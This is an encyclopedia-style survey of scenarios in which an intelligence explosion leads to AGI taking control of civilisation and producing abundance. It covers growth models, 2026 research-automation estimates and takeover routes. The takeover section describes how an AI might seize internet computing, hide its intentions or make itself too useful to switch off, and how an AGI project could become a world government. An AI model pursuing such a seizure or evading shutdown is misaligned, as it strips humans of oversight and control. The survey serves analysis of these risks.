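# Post-scarcity after an intelligence explosion: scenarios in which AGI takes over civilisation and turns it to human ends

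## What the scenario claims and the terms it uses

Post-scarcity after an intelligence explosion is a hypothetical future in which artificial intelligence surpasses human intelligence, takes charge of the world's economy and institutions, and runs them so that everybody has what they need. The idea belongs partly to writing about AI and partly to an older literature on abundance and the end of toil. In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, published an early and detailed version called the Sysop Scenario. Later writers have replaced his single machine with a government, a group of AI owners or a slowly automating economy.

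The versions share roughly the same chain of events. Developers build artificial general intelligence, which improves itself and designs its successors. The resulting systems, or the people who direct them, capture civilisation and repurpose its economy for human ends, and an era of abundance follows. Each step depends on conditions that the previous one does not supply, so a person can accept one step and still doubt the next.

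### The five stages and what joins them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do. *Can Intelligence Explode?*, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), uses a similar threshold of general intelligence at human level or beyond. This threshold matters because designing AI is cognitive work, so a system that can do all of it could in principle design its successor. To speed up AI progress, the system would have to do the research faster or more cheaply than people do, and have access to the chips, electricity and experiments the research needs.

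If it does, an intelligence explosion may follow. This is a period in which AI systems improve AI, each improvement speeds up the next, and capability rises very fast. The result would be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, and than human organisations, in nearly every domain. The definition includes organisations because a machine that can out-think any one person still faces ministries, armies and firms in which thousands of people pool their work.

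An explosion also requires returns to stay high even though the remaining problems tend to be harder. Hutter, following the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that intelligence may have limits, returns may diminish, or designers may get stuck at a local maximum, where no small change improves the design although better designs exist. Disasters, deliberate prevention or disinclination could also stop an explosion. Hutter thought disinclination the most likely of these, though not very likely.

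Many people use "singularity" as a synonym for the intelligence explosion, but the term has at least two meanings. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge uses it for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing models of the future stop working. Hutter uses it in a mathematical sense, for an infinite change in some observable quantity within a finite time. He illustrates this with an argument of Yudkowsky's, which assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of research and that the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so speed would pass every finite bound within four years. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent this, and says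 that engineering difficulties could end the process much earlier. The post-scarcity scenario doesn't require infinite speed, only machines capable enough to take over a civilisation and run it.

Capture is the point at which an AI system, or those who direct it, gains lasting control over the world's main economic, military and political decisions. Superintelligence leads to capture only if it is used to gain factories, money, weapons or authority, and if rivals lack the means to resist. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The result could be a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, whether an AI, a government or an alliance. Humans could also lose their influence without any seizure of power, through many small delegations to AI, which is called gradual disempowerment.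 Concern about machines taking control predates these terms. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's expectation in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control.

Repurposing means redirecting the captured economy and institutions toward chosen ends, here the needs and wishes of humans. This step depends on what the controller wants rather than what it can do. If the AI itself is in control, the outcome depends on whether it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intend. If a company or a government directs the AI, alignment is not enough, because a perfectly obedient system serves its directors, who may have no interest in providing for other people. The remaining step, to a post-singularity era of abundance, depends on more ordinary conditions. Production has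 to grow far enough, the output has to reach people, and the arrangement has to last.

Some failures along this chain are worse than others. If AI research runs into diminishing returns, the world keeps its present institutions and gains very good software, but if alignment fails after capture, nobody may be left in a position to correct the result. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that people would no longer need to work after the explosion, and that either utopia or extermination would follow, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He said the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

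### Three meanings of post-scarcity

"Post-scarcity" covers conditions with quite different requirements. In the most modest sense, everyone's basic needs for food, clothing, shelter and medical care are secure. Prices, wages and very large inequalities could still exist above that minimum, and achieving it depends as much on how a society shares its output as on how much it produces.

In a more ambitious sense of post-scarcity, machines make most goods with hardly any human labour and with cheap energy and materials, so those goods cost next to nothing, as an extra copy of a digital file does now. People would still have to pay, queue or compete for anything machines cannot make more of, and economists doubt that this category would be small.

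In its most extreme sense, post-scarcity means a world without trade-offs. It is hard to see how any technology could bring that about, because two people cannot each have the same island to themselves, and nobody can spend the same evening both at the opera and at home with their children.

Used without qualification, "post-scarcity" best fits a meaning near the middle of the range, in which goods that meet human needs are so plentiful that everyone can have them at little or no cost. How much of the five-stage chain the argument needs depends on the meaning chosen. A rich and determined government might meet everyone's basic needs through taxes and public services, without superintelligence. Making most kinds of goods nearly free would require a change in production itself, which an explosion in technology could help bring about, though no amount of intelligence could remove every trade-off.

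### Where the ideas come from

The argument for an intelligence explosion is usually traced to Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design even better ones. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

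Good's earlier essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) is more concrete and comes close to the whole scenario. Good supposed that the main difficulty lay in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with the potential of the baby Newton only slightly more than that. People would educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. He expected unemployment and overpopulation to follow, and machines to give political and economic advice on dealing with both. He thought that sooner or later there should be only one such oracle, under the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, the two would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to join together, which Good called "a possible route to world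 government". The essay is half joking in tone, and Good said that his expectations might be wrong and that his date, 1978, was a guess.

Vinge accepted Good's mechanism but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, he argued, would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He described a servant like the one the post-scarcity scenario promises, with a thousand times its owner's abilities, that would grant every safe wish, and he called it a wonderful dream. But he thought that rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it weaker than unrestricted machines, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. Vinge also distinguished abundance from the singularity. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He said he would be surprised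 if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Earlier predictions of abundance did not depend on such a machine. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during the Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, which requires steady growth of 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He concluded that if the world avoided major wars and large population growth, it might solve "the economic problem" in that time, or at least come close. By this he meant something close to the modest sense of post-scarcity. He thought people's absolute needs, which they feel whatever their neighbours have, could be met to the point where they preferred to put their energies elsewhere. But he allowed that relative needs, which people satisfy only by standing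 above their neighbours, might be insatiable. He suggested a fifteen-hour week to share out the remaining work, feared a general "nervous breakdown" among people who had lost their traditional purpose, and expected the change to come gradually.

Half of Keynes's prediction came true, despite a world war and a great rise in population. According to Project Syndicate (2014), developed countries were about as rich as he had expected, but most people there worked much longer hours than he had foreseen. Repurposing an economy toward leisure and need therefore seems to take separate effort, even when output is high enough.

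In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism*, the American anarchist Murray Bookchin (1971) held that the technology of his day had brought society to the "threshold" of post-scarcity. Machines already made machines, he argued, and could begin to provide food, shelter, clothing and a wide range of luxuries without grinding daily toil. He did not think plentiful goods alone amounted to post-scarcity, and compared that view to regarding a living organism as merely a large quantity of chemicals. For him, the term also had to include the freedom and security that abundance makes possible, which he thought required the end of private property, distribution according to need, and a stateless, decentralised society. In a 1967 essay, reprinted in part by RevoltLib, he warned that the same technology gave the state weapons, detection devices and propaganda on an unprecedented scale. He also argued there that people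 no longer had to endure scarcity and that the existing order now had to enforce it.

Neither Keynes nor Bookchin thought abundance required anyone to take over civilisation. Keynes expected it to come from science and compound interest, and Bookchin saw concentrated power as the main obstacle to abundance that was already possible. Unlike them, writers who join the two traditions have to explain why abundance should require a single controlling power, or at least why it would survive one.

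### Could, will and should

Three claims often appear together in this literature: that the scenario could happen, that it will, and that people should try to bring it about. Each needs different support. For the first, it is enough that the conditions at each stage can hold together. The second needs probabilities, and the probability of the whole scenario falls with each uncertain stage. If each of the five stages has an 80 per cent chance, given the stages before it, the whole scenario has a chance of about 33 per cent. Abundance could still arrive by another route, as Keynes expected. The third claim depends on values, the alternatives, and how bad the failures are.

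Vinge predicted that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." His reason was that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a ban merely ensures somebody else gets there first. That may be sound, but it covers only the explosion, because competition pushes builders toward more capable machines without obviously pushing the winner to provide for everyone else. Vinge did not recommend the outcome, since he counted human extinction among the possibilities. Good came closer to a recommendation, opening his 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine.

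Recent titles show the same spread. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, phrase theirs as a conditional, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). Both titles concern the explosion, which comes two stages before an economy run for human benefit.

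Someone can consistently believe that this scenario is possible but neither likely nor worth attempting. Suppose a physicist accepts that a superintelligence could run the world economy for everybody's good, because she knows of no law of nature against it. She predicts that it will not, because she expects whoever gains control to keep the output. She would oppose the attempt even if the odds were better, because nobody could reverse a takeover that went wrong. News that AI research is speeding up might lead her to expect the intelligence explosion sooner, but it would not answer either of her objections.

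## From AGI to rapid growth in technology and industry

Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explosion may not follow, because ideas can become harder to find and research can run short of inputs other than intelligence.

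### How AI research could feed on itself

The loop starts when a developer runs many copies of an AI system on its own chips and uses them to improve AI. The copies propose and test changes to the training method, and the developer builds the useful ones into the next system. That system may do research tasks its predecessor could not, or do the same tasks with less computation, so that more copies can run on the same chips and find the next improvements faster.

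Most analyses hold the stock of chips fixed because, as Chan and colleagues explain, developers can use better software for further development almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

The research force could be very large even on existing chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on a task lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than present systems do. Copies of one system may also repeat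 each other's work.

Parts of the loop already exist. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. Whether such help leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how fast the gains shrink.

### The growth model and a worked example

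Economists usually describe research progress with an equation of this form:

dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of the software, R is the amount of research going into it, and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

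Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c·R^λ·A^(−β). If the number of human researchers is constant and β is positive, this rate falls as A rises. Human-led fields have avoided the slowdown by continually adding researchers.

AI makes R depend on A. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and A measures how much research each chip can deliver. Doubling A then doubles R, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

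Small differences between the exponents λ and β can determine whether growth leads to an explosion or gradually slows. If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β) = 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the sixth takes six months. If the two exponents are swapped, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, and the sixth takes two years.

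In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 7.7 years, as in the series Hutter took from Yudkowsky. In practice, as Chan and colleagues accept, returns must eventually fall as AI nears physical and computational limits, but nobody knows how many doublings would happen before then.

Another worked example uses averages of estimates from real research, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling then takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. By then, a year's worth of progress at the present pace takes about five weeks. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Halving both exponents would leave their ratio unchanged, and growth would still accelerate, but the tenfold speed-up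 would take about 32 months.

### What the estimates show

Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, called r, or the return to research effort. Growth accelerates when r is above 1. During steady growth, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, so researchers can estimate it without measuring λ and β separately. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. As logarithmic growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07.

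Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates, most of them based on how efficiently developers can train a model rather than on how cheaply they can run one:

| Basis of the estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
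| Running costs of AI models, with training data as a check (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the range for language models lies wholly above 1, and even that may be too high. Chan and colleagues note that software and computing power grew together over the years the data cover, so some apparent software gains may have come from more chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. The range could also be too low, because most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training. Research input is hard to measure too. Ho and Whitfill counted the people publishing papers in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields.

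Using a single r also implicitly assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one, which is questionable. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work each chip delivers on those tasks. An explosion needs fast enough progress in both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

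Tadepalli finds capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, and efficiency returns of 1.07, as given earlier. When he draws the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, an explosion occurs in 49 per cent of draws. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the input ranges cover only the published evidence, which comes from past AI development. His more robust result is that efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck, since it has the lower returns in 80 per cent of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

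### What could slow AI research

Tadepalli's calculation leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments. A researcher who thinks of a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work outside final training runs. A large number of AI researchers on fixed hardware might have far more ideas than they could test.

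*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the conditions for an explosion depend on how easily thinking can replace experiments. If thinking replaces them easily, the condition is still that λ exceeds β. If each contributes a constant share to research, λ multiplied by thinking's share must exceed β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, that share would have to be above 75 per cent. At 70 per cent, the product is only 0.56, and growth slows. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, an explosion requires each discovery to make the next one easier, in which case a constant number of human researchers could have caused one without AI. Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure how easily thinking replaces experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

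Developers might escape this limit by learning more from small experiments. Chan and colleagues observe that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, but may learn little from them about what works in the largest ones. Better algorithms may also help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues model an extreme case in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where T is training compute and A measures algorithmic progress. Once A exceeds T, further discoveries don't increase capability until the developer gets more chips.

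Data and time also limit how fast AI can improve. According to Chan and colleagues, the amount of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI systems can generate their own practice material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but in biology checking an answer may require a slow laboratory experiment. Large training runs can take three months or more. Better researchers could not skip them, but they could improve an existing model repeatedly after its main training or find ways to train the next one faster.

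### Measurements from 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes in half of its attempts. Tadepalli reports from METR's figures that the time horizon of the leading models doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or every 131 days counting from 2023. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months, and calculate that AI could do projects lasting several months by mid-2028 if this trend continues.

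The trend does not measure how much faster research is going. The tasks come mainly from software and research, and a model that fails half of them would still need close supervision. Success on such tests also does not always raise productivity in real work. Tadepalli uses an estimate that attributes 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. If that split is right and computing power stopped growing, the doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 285.

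Figures from the companies address the question more directly but are harder to check. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI completed 26 per cent of its AI research and development with only high-level human supervision in August, up from about 1 per cent early in the year. Anthropic's researchers sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had taken over each. They published only the overall shares, so outsiders cannot see which tasks remain. The remaining tasks matter most if they slow down the rest of the work.

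OpenAI's spending rose just as sharply. Willison (2026) describes a company chart in which the median researcher's daily use of AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. High spending suggests that researchers find the tools useful, but it doesn't measure what their research produces. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, OpenAI's newest system in their account, still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

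Cunningham and colleagues try to use such evidence to test whether the loop can already sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Raising a model's score by one point requires algorithms that are roughly 15 per cent more efficient, and they estimate that developing these takes about 15 per cent more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a model one point better makes researchers at least 15 per cent more productive.

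They estimate that recent progress has made engineers about 9 per cent more productive per point, based on a fourfold gain over 16 points, though they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive.

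But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the recent return would already have reached about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the return is increasing, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It is evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining on average over this period, but weak evidence about the next few model generations. Like Cunningham and colleagues, Tadepalli finds returns to research close to 1, but the two estimates share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

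Forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different events. The AI Futures Project's update puts the intelligence explosion in 2027. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that some AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. They also cite an August 2025 METR study in which forecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction.

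Clark's prediction could come true without any tripling, because a system might build its successor unaided while diminishing returns kept progress at its old pace. The superforecasters also gave their answers before most of the 2026 evidence existed. The main remaining disagreement is about what happens after automation, where there is the least data.

### From better AI to better technology

An intelligence explosion might have little effect outside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones, for example if AI became superb at coding and other work that computers can check but remained mediocre at running a hospital. The economic effects so far are small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000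 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that an intelligence explosion would lead to a technology explosion and then an industrial explosion. The intelligence explosion would produce a vast supply of AI researchers, whose work in other sciences would cause the technology explosion. The new technology would include capable robots, which would cause the industrial explosion by building more robots and factories.

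"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" forecasts that the technology explosion will produce "a century in a decade", meaning as much technological progress in ten years as the world would otherwise make in a hundred. If progress from 1925 onwards had run ten times faster, the first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and people would have landed on the Moon in 1929.

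Their calculation applies the same kind of growth equation to technology as a whole, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. Because β is much larger than λ, better technology does not sustain its own acceleration, and progress depends on continued growth in research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. To make progress ten times faster, it would first have to rise about 21-fold and then grow by 40 per cent a year to maintain the new pace, a total increase of roughly 600-fold over ten years.

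MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could supply far more research effort. They estimate that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many AI researchers each year. Their conservative scenario starts once AI matches the world's human research effort. It assumes slower growth, of fivefold a year, and no self-sustaining loop of AI improving its own software. Research effort would still rise about ten-million-fold in a decade, enough in their model for more than 300 years of progress. The technology explosion therefore does not depend on an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, as long as AI research effort keeps growing quickly.

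The argument is weakest where it assumes that AI thinking can replace most of what goes into research. A drug trial has to wait for patients to respond, and engineers can't learn from running a chemical plant until it is built. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for such delays. They argue that AI would also design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. They add that slow fields need not hold back the average, since a century of progress could come from fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology.

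That last argument matters less for post-scarcity, because most people's material needs are food, energy, housing and medicine, and a revolution in mathematics would help only if it led to better ways of providing them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss a less favourable model, in which research is so hard to divide up that progress rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers. The ten-million-fold increase then makes progress only about 13 times faster, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. They concede that the case is no longer clear under those assumptions. Chan and colleagues also allow that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulatory compliance all take time.

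### Robots that build robots

In an ordinary economy, a firm that keeps adding machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. If robots can do nearly all skilled physical work, including mining, construction and the manufacture of more robots, this limit disappears. Industry can then grow as fast as its machines can build copies of themselves.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of automated factories that can build an equal number of new factories in two years. If three quarters of them do so while the rest make other goods, the number of factories grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years, doubling about every two and a half years. Ten doublings would raise production about a thousandfold in 25 years. If only a quarter of the factories built more factories, each doubling would take more than six years, and the same growth would take about 62. An economy that gives people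 more goods at the start therefore grows more slowly.

The number of robots might grow faster than the number of factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a $100,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year and works about five times as many hours. It earns its owner $250,000 a year and costs perhaps $25,000 to run, so it pays for itself in under six months. An owner who spent all the earnings on more robots would double their number in that time. But this assumes that the price of the work stays the same. As millions of robots compete to do it, the price would fall and each robot would take longer to pay for itself, unless robots became cheaper just as quickly.

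Robots might well become cheaper. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of total production. If robots followed the same pattern, a 100,000-fold increase in total production would cut their price by about 97.5 per cent, from $100,000 to around $2,500. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week, as evidence that complex machines could in principle reproduce very quickly. They do not predict such speeds for industry, and robots, unlike fruit flies, depend on semiconductor factories.

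The first stage would be slower, because people would have to build the early robots and the factories that make them, and expand the supply of chips and electricity. New power stations and high-technology factories take about one to three years to build, not counting permit delays, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. Materials could also cause delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that raising the world's energy use a hundredfold with present solar technology would take about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the amount in known and estimated deposits. They expect better mining or substitutes to fill the gap, but someone would have to develop these first.

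Political resistance could delay the process at any point. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if a single country waived its permit rules and grew as fast as it could, it would soon have most of the world's industry. The country would also have to import chips, materials and machines until it could make its own, and its suppliers might refuse to sell them. If it could keep growing, though, a modest early lead could become an overwhelming one.

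## How an AI system or its owners could gain control of civilisation

To control civilisation, whoever has a technological lead would have to gain and keep control of other people's economies, armies and governments. A country with a thousand times its neighbours' industry could probably defeat them, but it would still have to establish control over them. An AI system could take control for itself, the company or government that builds AGI could acquire it, or people could hand it over one decision at a time without anyone planning the result.

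### An AI system takes control

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson used their shared blog to debate takeover by a single machine. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is slang for an intelligence explosion.

Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's argument roughly as follows. A machine can rewrite its own code and redesign its hardware, whereas people change themselves mostly by thinking new thoughts. The machine therefore improves faster than people do, and faster still as it gets smarter. A system that grows faster eventually overtakes one that grows more slowly, however far behind it starts. If the difference in growth rates is large enough, a single computer could go "in a few days" from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

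The rest of the world's head start matters little in this argument. Suppose a machine begins with a thousandth of the capability of the rest of the world and doubles its own every month, while the rest of the world stands still. It catches up after ten months, since ten doublings multiply its capability by 1,024. Starting from a millionth would add only ten months. But the calculation assumes that the machine can keep doubling without outside help, that nobody copies its methods, and that nobody turns it off. In his own version of the argument, Yudkowsky expected a threshold below which an AI would be too weak to improve itself much and above which it would improve rapidly.

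A very capable system would still need some reason to take control. The usual argument is that resources help with almost any goal. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, from the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two people become rivals if there is too little energy for both projects. An AI that pursued one goal as far as it could would likewise compete with everyone else who uses energy. AI Impacts replies that a system can tend to bring about an outcome without seeking everything that might help. Such a system might run a factory well without ever trying to acquire a second one, and there would then be no takeover.

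If the system did try to gain control, it would next need resources its developer could not take away. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might take over the poorly defended computing power on the internet and then defend it against other AIs. He also imagined a self-improving AI inventing self-replicating molecular factories, which would let it make things without human industry. Without such technology, the system would depend on the people who run mines, power stations and chip factories, and they could refuse to work for it or cut off its electricity. It would have to hide its intentions or make itself too useful to switch off until robots could do those jobs.

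Finally, the system would have to overcome armies, police forces and other AI systems. This is much harder if several developers have systems of similar ability, because those developers can use their systems to detect and oppose a takeover. The sequence also depends on the system's developer having failed to make it obey.

A successful takeover would not have to be bad for people. In the debate, Yudkowsky objected when Hanson seemed to treat dominance and unfriendliness as the same thing. He wrote that a mind more powerful than any other might not "run around killing people or telling them what to do".

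### The builders of AGI become a world government

A perfectly obedient AI could also let the people it obeys gain control of civilisation. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short research note labelled as work in progress, explains how the first project to build AGI could become a world government without setting out to.

The argument assumes that developers can align AI. Somebody has to write the constitution, or model specification, that sets out how the AI should behave, settle the cases it leaves unclear, and approve any changes. The most obvious arrangement is to give the final say to the project's governing board. The board would then control the behaviour of the project's AI and of the later systems the project builds.

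A large intelligence explosion would turn that AI into superintelligence. Unless others stepped in quickly, the project would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought suggests that the project might then automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build its own army very quickly, and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. It might also manoeuvre other countries into doing what it wanted, stop them from developing superintelligence, and seize the resources of space. Forethought admits that this list is speculative.

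At that point the project would decide what happened to the world. It could choose whether to give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders. This is why Forethought speaks of a de facto world government. Other countries might keep their parliaments and courts, but the world would be a singleton if one project could overrule all of them.

According to Forethought, the likelihood that an AI system or its owners gain control of civilisation depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it can be sustained, and how concentrated it is. Speed and duration affect how far ahead a leading project can get. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable once the explosion has lasted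 six months. But if growth stops after two monthly doublings, the leader is never more than four times as capable, and the follower catches up six months after the leader reaches its limit. The leader therefore has to secure a lasting advantage before its lead disappears.

Concentration means the extent to which the project can get through the explosion without outsiders. A project has little need to bargain with anyone while it is improving its software on chips it already owns, but once it needs more chips, power stations and robots, it has to keep many suppliers willing to deal with it. The software stage is therefore probably the most concentrated. A project could finish that stage with very capable AI and still need years of cooperation from other countries before it controlled much physical industry, though its AI might be good enough to obtain that cooperation by persuasion or threats.

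Forethought says that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be, and that it cannot rule out a high degree of all three. That is reason enough to take the scenario seriously, but not to assign it a particular probability.

Forethought thinks an AI project run by a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government starts with far more police and military power, can monitor the company, and can take it over or threaten to. But a seizure would only transfer control of the AI from the company's board to the government. If that government keeps the lead in AI, the rest of the world faces the same risk of takeover from a more powerful opponent.

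No higher authority can restrain a government's own project in the same way, so other countries have to. They could threaten war, or refuse to supply components needed to make chips, unless the leading country gave them access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Members of an alliance could restrain one another, but outsiders would find an alliance harder to threaten than a single country, because it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and might include the whole supply chain for chips.

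Foreign governments might also have only a few months to notice the explosion, agree that it endangered them, and convince the leader that they would carry out these threats. Forethought warns that countries left outside might steal the model, take shortcuts on safety or launch attacks. The fear that makes their threats credible could therefore start a war or lead them to build a dangerous system of their own.

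*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a slower way for a few organisations to gain this much power. In its scenario, governments that want economic growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies their own, looser rules. This helps the companies buy up other businesses, including in energy and logistics, until they own a large part of the world economy. Because their products matter so much to national security, the companies then become partners of the state and part of its security apparatus. They could punish a foreign country by denying it access to AI, which Carvalho compares to a national strike.

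In Carvalho's scenario, a government has little reason to seize the company because the two already work together. He considers this scenario unlikely but catastrophic, and says the concentration of power depends on how easily other companies can catch up with the leaders. He also doubts that abundance would follow. If AI and robots replaced people under these conditions, he thinks GDP could shrink dramatically, because the small group in control would have no reason to produce for everyone else.

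### People hand over decisions until AI runs most of civilisation

Humans could lose control of civilisation without anyone wanting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that small improvements in AI could remove people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. People have this influence partly because they vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have some reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. As AI takes over human work and thinking, votes and purchases count for less, and institutions depend less on people.

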